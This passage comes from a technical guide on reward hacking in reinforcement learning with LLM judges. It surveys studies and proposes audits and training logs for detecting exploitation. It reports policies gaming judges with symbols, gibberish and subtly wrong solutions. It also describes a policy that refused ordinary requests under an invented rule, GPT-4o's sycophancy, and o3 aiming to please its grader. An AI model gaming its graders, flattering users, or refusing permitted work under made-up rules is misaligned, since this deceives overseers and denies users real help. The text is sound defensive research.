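An average acceptance rate can also hide a wrong answer that the judge usually accepts. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of answers made up only of symbols. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used the same prompt and found that the model accepted one symbol 69% of the time.

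Newer judges can have the same weakness. Lyu and colleagues tested two models released in 2026 on 14 patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected almost all the patterns but accepted one of them, a single symbol, on 84.7% of problems.

### The more accurate judge that failed

A list of such flaws doesn't show which one a policy will find, if any. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems in two runs, one with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, as the judge, and the other with the same model fine-tuned for verification. In both runs, the judge graded only the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected.

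On a test set of such responses, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. Yet the fine-tuned judge was the one the policy exploited. After about 450 training steps, the reward surged while GPT-4o's grades for the policy's outputs fell, because the policy had started writing single symbols and long strings of gibberish.

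The original judge had similar flaws. It accepted 23.6% of symbol-only answers and 20.8% of gibberish, compared with 29.5% and 10.6% after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original judge. But both runs started from the same policy, so its ability can't be the whole explanation.

### Exposure

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

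exposure = share of the policy's outputs that show the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on the pattern

Multiplying this by the number of outputs per training step gives the expected number of rewarded outputs per step, which is the form they report. Here are two invented patterns in a run with 256 outputs per step:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's outputs | 1% | 4% |
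| Judge's false-positive rate | 90% | 40% |
| Outputs per step | 2.56 | 10.24 |
| Rewarded outputs per step | 2.3 | 4.1 |

Pattern B produces almost twice as many rewards as pattern A, so the policy will probably exploit it first, even though pattern A looks more dangerous when the judge is tested alone. A pattern that the policy never writes has an exposure of zero, even if the judge always accepts it.

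### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their 14 patterns included symbols, gibberish, generic openings, unsupported claims to be correct and text that imitates instructions to the grader.

The policy almost never produced these patterns by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of them, which would give fewer than 0.03 rewarded outputs per step even if the judge accepted them all. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a short fine-tuning stage, where each made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three starting policies and rotated these shares among the patterns, so that each pattern had each share once. This made a pattern's frequency independent of how often the judges accepted it.

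They then measured each starting policy's actual frequencies and each judge's false-positive rate on 471 problems. The 36 main runs, of 300 steps each, were divided as follows:

- 24 runs with four judges, on both hard and easy problems
- 9 runs with three more judges, on hard problems only
- 3 control runs, in which the policy's fine-tuning data contained none of the patterns

A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong, accepted outputs had risen by more than five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs:

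| Method of ranking the patterns | Runs in which the first exploited pattern ranked top |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest frequency nor the highest false-positive rate.

The false-positive rate is still useful for ruling patterns out. Lyu and colleagues calculated the probability that each measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the 24 runs with the first four judges, the probability was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for frequency. Exposure's main advantage is in identifying the pattern the policy will exploit first.

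The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests. Six further runs each had their own starting policy, and only two patterns were added to the fine-tuning data, in 3% to 3.8% of examples. The researchers chose each pair so that ranking by exposure would differ from one of the two simpler rankings, by false-positive rate alone or by frequency alone. They recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in four runs, and frequency alone in the other two.

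Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would start. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the number of rewarded outputs per step. The fitted formula predicts a start at about step 119 for pattern A and about step 66 for pattern B. The 90% range around such a prediction runs from about half the predicted step to almost twice it.

These runs also help to explain the puzzle of the two judges. Lyu and colleagues tested both with the same starting policies:

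| | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| False-positive rate on one symbol | 13% | 63% |
| False-positive rate on one generic opening | 37% | 61% |
| Runs on hard problems with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Fine-tuning made the judge better at grading real attempts but worse at rejecting these two empty answers. The accuracy figure covers only the real attempts. The same thing probably happened in Huang and colleagues' runs, though they didn't measure how often their policy produced the patterns before training.

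### Why hard prompts are riskier

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved 16.6% of the time. There was none on easy problems, which it solved 76.1% of the time, even when a pattern appeared in as many as 9.4 rewarded outputs per step.

The group-relative advantage explains much of this. On a hard problem, a degenerate answer may be the only one of eight that the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of about 2.47. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets about 0.54. (These figures use the sample standard deviation; the population standard deviation gives 2.65 and 0.58.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. On average, an accepted degenerate answer therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

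The judges accepted 14.7% of the degenerate answers in both sets, so they weren't more lenient on hard problems. Without the division by the standard deviation, an accepted answer would still have a larger advantage on hard problems (about 0.8) than on easy ones (0.3 to 0.4).

A pattern also becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average output. Lyu and colleagues include this in a second score, where q is the share of all the starting policy's outputs that the judge accepts:

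frequency × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For the two invented patterns, the results are:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems (q = 21%) | +0.017 | +0.019 |
| Easy problems (q = 64%) | +0.005 | −0.020 |

On easy problems, training would make pattern B rarer. On hard problems, B scores only slightly higher than A, and A scores higher if q is above about 23%. A designer who found these two patterns should fix both. In all 18 experimental runs with exploitation, the first exploited pattern ranked highest on both this score and exposure, but this score was better at identifying which patterns on easy problems the policy wouldn't exploit.

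The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But in *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found a related effect in programming, where the policy could cheat the tests that checked its code. Cheating took over earlier when training went from easy problems to hard ones than it did with many other orders. They suggest that hard problems late in training leave few correct answers to compete with the cheating.

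### Errors that spread from prompt to prompt

A judge can wrongly accept an empty answer to almost any question, so a policy that learns to give one on one prompt is rewarded for it on others too. Many false positives don't carry over to other prompts like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied Python problems with about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting policy and counted those that passed the usual tests but failed a set of about a hundred others.

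This count predicted well where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across problems, but it didn't predict damage to the policy. The false rewards raised the training score by 8.37 points, yet the policy ended up only 0.20 points worse on new problems than one trained with the stronger tests. The share of false positives stayed flat for 400 steps. The largest group of falsely rewarded programs contained 55 programs, all different, so there was probably no single trick for the policy to learn.

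By contrast, Deng and colleagues describe a set-up in which ordinary mistakes that passed the visible tests were common. Programs that just returned the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training. Exposure is therefore most useful when an auditor groups outputs by a trick that works on many prompts, rather than by the mistake in each output.

Some judges reward a feature of an otherwise ordinary answer, such as a favourite word. For these, it also matters whether the feature tends to occur in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge and added a bonus for one feature at a time. The odds ratio in the table is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers during the first 60 steps, and below 1 if it was less common:

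| Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

These results are for instruction-following. Across this task and medical questions, the policy never exploited two of the eight combinations of task and feature. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of those features.

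Egashira and colleagues found the same tendency when their checker accepted any answer containing a chosen three-word phrase. A rare phrase could spread if it usually came with correct answers, because training rewarded those answers anyway, but rare phrases that came with wrong answers disappeared. When the starting policy never wrote the phrase, training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

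### The audit step by step

1. Sample a few thousand outputs from the starting policy with the settings that it will use in training, and keep the results for hard prompts separate. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 outputs for each set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run.
2. Have the judge score these outputs with exactly the prompt and settings it will have in training, and compare its verdicts with the gold measure. People should read the wrong answers that it accepted and group them by what they have in common.
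3. Test the judge on known degenerate answers, each paired with a few hundred prompts. Record the false-positive rate for each exact answer, not just the average for similar ones.
4. Multiply each pattern's frequency by its false-positive rate and by the number of outputs per step.
5. Rank the patterns, and check which of them the judge accepts more often than the policy's average output.
6. Patch the patterns at the top of the list. The simplest patch is a rule that rejects them before they reach the judge.
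7. Repeat the audit with the patched judge. If the policy has had more fine-tuning in the meantime, sample it again.

The gold measure in the second step can also be wrong. When Zhang checked the programs that passed the weaker tests but failed the stronger ones, only about 48% were definitely wrong.

The last step matters because the policy may exploit another pattern once one is blocked. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the first pattern the policy had exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time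 and the policy's average output 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

The audit can't show that an exposure is low enough to be safe. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern that produced fewer than 1.92 rewarded outputs per step, but those runs lasted only 300 steps. If the timing formula holds for much lower exposures, which is untested, a pattern that produces 0.1 rewarded outputs per step would take over after about 3,000 steps. A sample of 4,000 can't rule out such a pattern, because even if a pattern never appears in the sample, we can only conclude that its frequency is probably below 0.075%, which allows up to 0.19 rewarded outputs per step.

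If a judge gives graded scores, a designer could replace the false-positive rate with how much the judge overrates the pattern on average. Lyu and colleagues tested only judges that accept or reject answers.

### What the audit can miss

Lyu and colleagues deliberately trained the policy to produce the patterns, which made up about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples in the main runs. A policy can also pick up similar patterns by accident when it learns from another model's outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of such outputs contained cheating, and two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues' experiments don't show how well exposure predicts patterns that emerge on their own. They also used one small policy and one kind of mathematics problem, and a larger policy may find other patterns.

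Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first pattern takes over. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the policy later switched to the other one, which the judge accepted more often. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, the group's average reward is close to the judge's acceptance rate for that pattern, so only answers that the judge accepts more often can gain. Before a long run, a designer should therefore also patch patterns with very high false-positive rates, even if they are low on the list.

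Comparing different training plans is harder than comparing patterns within one run. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that cheated more often at first could take longer to reach the point where half its outputs were cheating. The order of the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt and the learning rate all changed the timing. They fitted a simulator to ten runs with a smaller model and used it to predict when new plans would reach that point. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same plan. The prompt orders they chose with the simulator delayed that point by 96.6% on average. The simulator requires a way to detect cheating and some completed runs on the same prompts, so it suits a team that trains repeatedly on similar data.

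The audit also misses any pattern that appears in neither the samples nor the list of known degenerate answers. A policy may learn to write fluent wrong solutions that it almost never wrote before training, so its outputs still need checking during the run, even if the audit found no problems.

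## Recognising when written answers fool the judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school mathematics with judges that received each problem and solution but no reference answer. When a 3-billion-parameter judge scored a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 in 150 steps. Over the same steps, the share of correct answers fell from 0.33 to 0.25, although the run would have looked successful from the reward alone.

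These shares also give a lower limit on the judge's false-positive rate. If the judge accepts a share A of the answers and a share C is correct, at least A − C of all the answers must be wrong but accepted, so

false-positive rate ≥ (A − C) / (1 − C)

In this run, the limit was about 36% before training and 88% after 150 steps.

### Wrong answers that look like ordinary work

The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced a typical example at step 57. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The question was how many they drew altogether. The policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, and then wrote

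5 + 8 + 28 = 31

The correct total is 41. Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate judge in the study, accepted this solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

A simple rule can reject the symbols and stock phrases that fooled judges in the audit experiments, but it can't reject a fluent solution with one mistake. Wang classified 220 answers that a judge had accepted but the answer checker had marked wrong. In 127, the first error was a bad plan, such as a missing step; in 54, it was an arithmetic slip; and in 28, it was a misread quantity. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones or about as long, so an alarm for unusually long answers wouldn't have caught them.

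### A control with correct rewards

Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04 during training in any of them. To find out whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the reference answers and tested the resulting policies on 500 held-out problems.

The larger policy gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so better rewards would have improved it when the judges' rewards didn't. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059). Its flat accuracy under the best judge therefore isn't evidence against that judge, because 150 steps of correct rewards didn't produce a detectable gain either.

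The control suggests that the weaker judges contributed to the losses in accuracy. At step 150, the smaller policy's logged accuracy was still 0.32 with correct rewards, but it was 0.09 with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the judge and 0.02 with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

### When sampled accuracy rises without new ability

Checking answers against a reference can also mislead a designer who does so only for answers produced for training. In Wang's study, the accuracy of those answers rose early on in 11 of the 12 combinations, even though accuracy on the held-out problems hardly changed.

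The two figures came from different ways of generating answers. During training, the policy samples its answers, picking each token partly at random. For the held-out test, Wang used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. At the start, the smaller policy was correct about 22% of the time with sampling and 33% with greedy decoding.

Training often concentrates probability on the answers that the policy already favours. This is called sampling sharpening, and it can raise sampled accuracy even if the policy learns to solve no new problems. Here is an invented case with two problems:

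| | Before | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: chance of the favoured answer, which is correct | 50% | 95% |
| Problem 2: chance of the favoured answer, which is wrong | 50% | 95% |
| Problem 2: chance of the correct answer | 10% | 1% |
| Average sampled accuracy | 30% | 48% |
| Accuracy of the favoured answers | 50% | 50% |

Wang found this pattern after 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge. The larger policy's sampled accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 0.23, but its greedy accuracy by only 0.035 (interval −0.024 to 0.094). The smaller policy gained 0.13 in sampled accuracy and 0.004 in greedy accuracy. A small gain in greedy accuracy is still possible in both cases.

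Sharpening also happened with correct rewards, so it isn't a sign that the policy is exploiting the judge. It can even be useful, because users who receive sampled answers will get the policy's best answer more often. But it is dangerous because it hides exploitation. In 33 of Wang's 42 judge-trained runs, the judge began accepting many more wrong answers before sampled accuracy peaked. A designer who saw only the rising sampled accuracy would have continued training.

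### Judge quality and the gap between judge and policy

In one account of judge failure, the difference in ability between policy and judge determines how quickly the policy learns to fool the judge. In another, the judge's own accuracy matters more. Wang measured that accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

To measure how badly each judge failed, Wang calculated how much of the possible rise in its false-positive rate had happened by steps 101–150. For example, if a judge starts by accepting 20% of wrong answers and ends by accepting 60%, the rate has risen by 40 points out of a possible 80, so the fooled fraction is 0.5. These are the results for the smaller policy:

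| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Correct answers at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
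| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

Over all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, so policies tended to fool the more accurate judges less. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and the real uncertainty is larger because the combinations share judges and policies. Within each model family, policies also fooled the larger judge less. Size is a poor predictor across families, though, since the fooled fractions of the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 0.37 to 0.85.

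The smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, while the larger policy took about 90 steps against the 7-billion-parameter one. The gap in ability between policy and judge was wider in the first pair, so this result counts against the idea that a larger gap protects the judge.

The twelve combinations of judge and policy can't separate the two explanations, because they include only two policies. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, so the gap is the AUC on another scale minus one of two constants, and the two explanations make similar predictions. Telling them apart would take more policies, especially ones clearly stronger than their judges. In the only combination with a judge smaller than the policy, the judge solved almost as many problems as the policy (58.5% and 61%). The policy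 fooled this judge no sooner than it fooled a judge of its own size, but both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so there was little room for a difference between them.

The AUC on the policy's own answers is a better guide for designers than the judge's size. Even the best judge in the table accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers late in training.

### Rubric judges with a known bias

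Wang and colleagues added bonuses for particular features to a rubric judge's scores. Rubric-graded writing has no reference answer for checking the judge, so they kept the original score and the bonus separate. They dated the start of exploitation to when the bonus made up enough of the reward and the feature was common enough among high-scoring answers.

An AI agent then tried to find the starting step from the training logs of the six runs in which the policy exploited the bonus:

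| Task | Feature with a bonus | Exploitation began | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Phrases of blessing | Step 68 | Step 75 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | Step 91 | Step 86 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | Step 132 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | Step 301 | Step 383 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | Step 460 | Step 454 |
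| Following instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 482 |

A run that looks healthy for 400 steps can therefore still go wrong, and once it does, the change can be fast. In every case except the format, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. The format probably spread more slowly because it was harder to write. When asked for each feature directly, the untrained policy produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

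Exploiting the judge also damaged the policies. On HealthBench, the policy that learned to praise itself while training on medical questions scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. But an AI-graded test of general ability can miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned to praise itself while training to follow instructions scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a bonus.

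The agent saw the step number, prompt, answer, total score and rubric. It didn't know there was a bonus or what it rewarded. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, measured how common the change was at each stage and narrowed down the step where the change began. It also read high-scoring answers to check the hypothesis.

It found exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also found all six, but their estimates were less precise. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. This makes sense, because an answer that compliments itself once looks harmless unless it is compared with early answers, which rarely did so.

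All six runs contained exploitation, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias, whereas a real judge may have several. A designer should use such an agent to choose which answers people read, and stop a run only after checking the agent's evidence.

### Medical criteria credited by mistake

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured the errors of unmodified judges. It trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in one set of runs and gpt-oss-120b as a strong judge in the other. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1%.

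Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. The researchers picked out the criteria that the judge credited at that point but hadn't credited at the previous one. They counted a new credit as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it. These are the shares of new credits that were wrong, weighted by the importance of each criterion:

| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
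|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, most of the weak judge's new credits were therefore wrong. The 65% figure applies only to new credits, because the measure leaves out criteria that the judge had already credited. New credits contain more errors than old ones even before the policy learns to exploit the judge, since they come only from criteria that the previous answer failed. The share of wrong credits can also rise when real improvements become rare, so it is best read alongside the panel's scores. In this run, the judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, which supports the conclusion that the policy was exploiting the judge.

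The result was the same on HealthBench. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge gave its highest scores at or near the end of training, so a designer who used them to choose a checkpoint would have picked one from after the HealthBench score had fallen. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

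The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were similar. In 36% of the errors, the judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer satisfied only some of the parts. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different claim, or one that only matched the topic. These proportions barely changed during training, so reading a few dozen errors early on would show what to look for later.

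Asking three frontier models about every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and compared the probabilities the policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric.

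Within each of the four main runs, this signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. It could be a useful early warning between more expensive checks, but it can't reveal a misspecified rubric, and neither can a panel that grades with the same rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when grading without it.

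### Judges that reason, and a gold judge that failed too

A policy trained with a stronger judge can also learn to fool the model that checks its answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold measure, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0–9 scores, and then used these judges to train policies on general user requests.

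Judges that gave a score without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies earned more and more reward from the training judge, but the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Judges that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem, but only if they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning:

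| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning learned only from rewards | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The judge in the last row agreed less with the gold judge than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, so agreement on fixed answers didn't predict the outcome of training.

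Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the last judge and found that the policy had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them and added text praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores. Rewriting its instructions to warn about this pattern didn't help.

As with EditScore and GPT-4.1, the training judge had probably copied the gold judge's blind spots, so gpt-oss-120b was no longer an independent check.

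This policy also won 89.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 was the evaluator. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, won 90.8% on those prompts and 86.2% on hard general prompts. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so these results don't show whether a judge from another developer would have made the same mistake.

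The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had found a new strategy. A sudden jump in a gold score is therefore a reason to read the answers, even though it looks like an improvement.

### Two cases from deployed models

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the new reward's effect.

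Before release, OpenAI's standard tests found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But those users' ratings weren't an independent check, because the model had been trained to earn the same kind of rating. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and later said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

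OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful case with better evidence about the cause. OpenAI's models had begun using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. By those figures, its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

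To find the cause, OpenAI compared how each reward scored training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would be expected to do so in about half.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Later models also trained on outputs that showed the habit, which helped it spread. The held-out set should therefore include prompts from outside the training task. Comparing outputs with and without a suspicious feature would work for any judge whose scores are logged.

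A policy may also learn to aim for whatever it expects the grader to like. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on conflicting claims about what users, developers and the grader preferred. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training progressed. OpenAI made the claims conflict because otherwise a model that followed the grader's supposed preference might just be assuming that the user shared it. If a policy aims for the grader's approval, it may try patterns that had no measurable exposure before training.

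Anthropic also said in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

### What to log and how often

Five measurements would have revealed most of the failures in these runs. The first four should use the same answers to at least 300 held-out prompts.

1. **The gold measure.** For mathematics, record both greedy and sampled accuracy. For writing, a panel of strong models can score every checkpoint, while people compare a smaller sample of old and new answers without knowing which is which.
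2. **The training judge's acceptance rate.** Plot it on the same chart as accuracy. For graded scores, plot the judge's average score next to the gold score.
3. **The false-positive rate on current answers.** Recalculate it at every check, because the rate from before training soon becomes outdated. With a rubric, check the newly credited criteria.
4. **The verdicts of a second judge.** Choose a model from another family that has never supplied the reward or taught the training judge.
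5. **A sample of answers.** Read about twenty that the judge accepted and the gold measure rejected, and compare recent high-scoring answers with early ones.

A second judge helps because some tricks work on only one model. When Wang showed Llama-3.2-3B the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama was hardly more likely to accept them than other wrong answers, but answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges did partly fool it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. It is therefore worth investigating when two judges disagree, but an answer isn't necessarily good because both accept it.

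Wang tested the policies every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that. Such frequent testing was necessary because the false-positive rate of the weakest judges rose substantially within 13 to 20 steps. For a longer run, a reasonable schedule is every 5 to 10 steps for the first 50 and every 25 until the end. Later runs still need checking after a clean one, because in an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, five of ten runs with the same judge collapsed, most of them into empty answers.

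A fixed limit on KL divergence can't replace these checks. In Wang's runs, the smaller policy had begun to fool the 3-billion-parameter judge at a divergence of 5 to 7 nats. The larger policy reached 13.5 to 15.8 nats before it began to fool the 7-billion-parameter judge.

Here is an invented log for 300 held-out problems:

| Step | Judge accepts | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy | False-positive rate | Second judge accepts |
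|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 27% | 40% | 25% | 47% |
| 25 | 61% | 39% | 42% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 77% | 40% | 41% | 65% | 52% |
| 75 | 89% | 34% | 35% | 85% | 50% |

At step 25, greedy accuracy has barely changed and the false-positive rate has risen by 15 points, more than its margin of error of about 10, even though the first two measurements look excellent. The designer should read the accepted wrong answers and run the next check sooner. By step 50, the judge's acceptance rate and false-positive rate have both risen again without a gain in greedy accuracy, so the run should stop. Waiting until accuracy clearly falls would allow another 25 steps of damage.

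A sensible rule is to stop training when acceptance and the false-positive rate both rise at two checks in a row while the gold measure stays flat or falls. Flat accuracy alone isn't enough reason to stop, since Wang's smaller policy didn't measurably improve with correct rewards either. A higher false-positive rate alone isn't enough, because the policy may still be learning. If the gold measure is rising too, the designer can continue with more frequent checks.

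Before stopping, the designer should check that the gold measure still works. In two of Wang's runs, accuracy was 1% and 6% under a strict answer checker because the policies had stopped marking their final answers in the required format. A more lenient checker found no drop. When a checker wrongly rejects correct answers, the judge's apparent false-positive rate rises, just as it does when the judge is fooled. Reading the twenty sampled answers would quickly show which problem it is.

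If the judge is at fault, the designer should go back to the last checkpoint before the false-positive rate rose. In the invented log, that is the starting policy, because the two-point gain in greedy accuracy at step 25 could easily be chance. Checkpoints chosen using the held-out prompts will score slightly better on those prompts than on new ones, so the final evaluation needs a separate set.

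## Recognising when images and visual answers fool the judge

When a policy produces pictures, reward hacking is often obvious in the pictures but can be invisible in the reward curve. For example, in *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. The prompts asked for pictures containing particular words, such as a billboard reading "gas next exit 2 miles", and the reward measured how accurately text-recognition software could read those words.

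The reward rose from 0.58 to 0.95, while the lettering grew until it dominated the pictures. One picture that should have shown a map showed only a giant banner. The software reads large, straight letters most reliably. It gave only 0.50 to a picture with slanted text that a human would read as correct, and 1.0 to a Flow-GRPO picture for the same prompt with big, upright text.

### A corrected score

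Wang and colleagues showed 21 people pictures for 20 prompts and asked them to pick the best of four versions. One version came from GDRO, their own method, which trains on images generated in advance. They also scored the pictures with UnifiedReward, which rates alignment with the prompt, coherence and style from 1 to 5. They combined these ratings with the reward:

corrected score = r × (û − 3) + 0.2

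where r is the text-reading reward and û is the average of the three ratings. The 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw.

| Policy | Reward (r) | Votes for best match to prompt | Votes for best quality | UnifiedReward average (û) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% | 3.43 | 0.449 |
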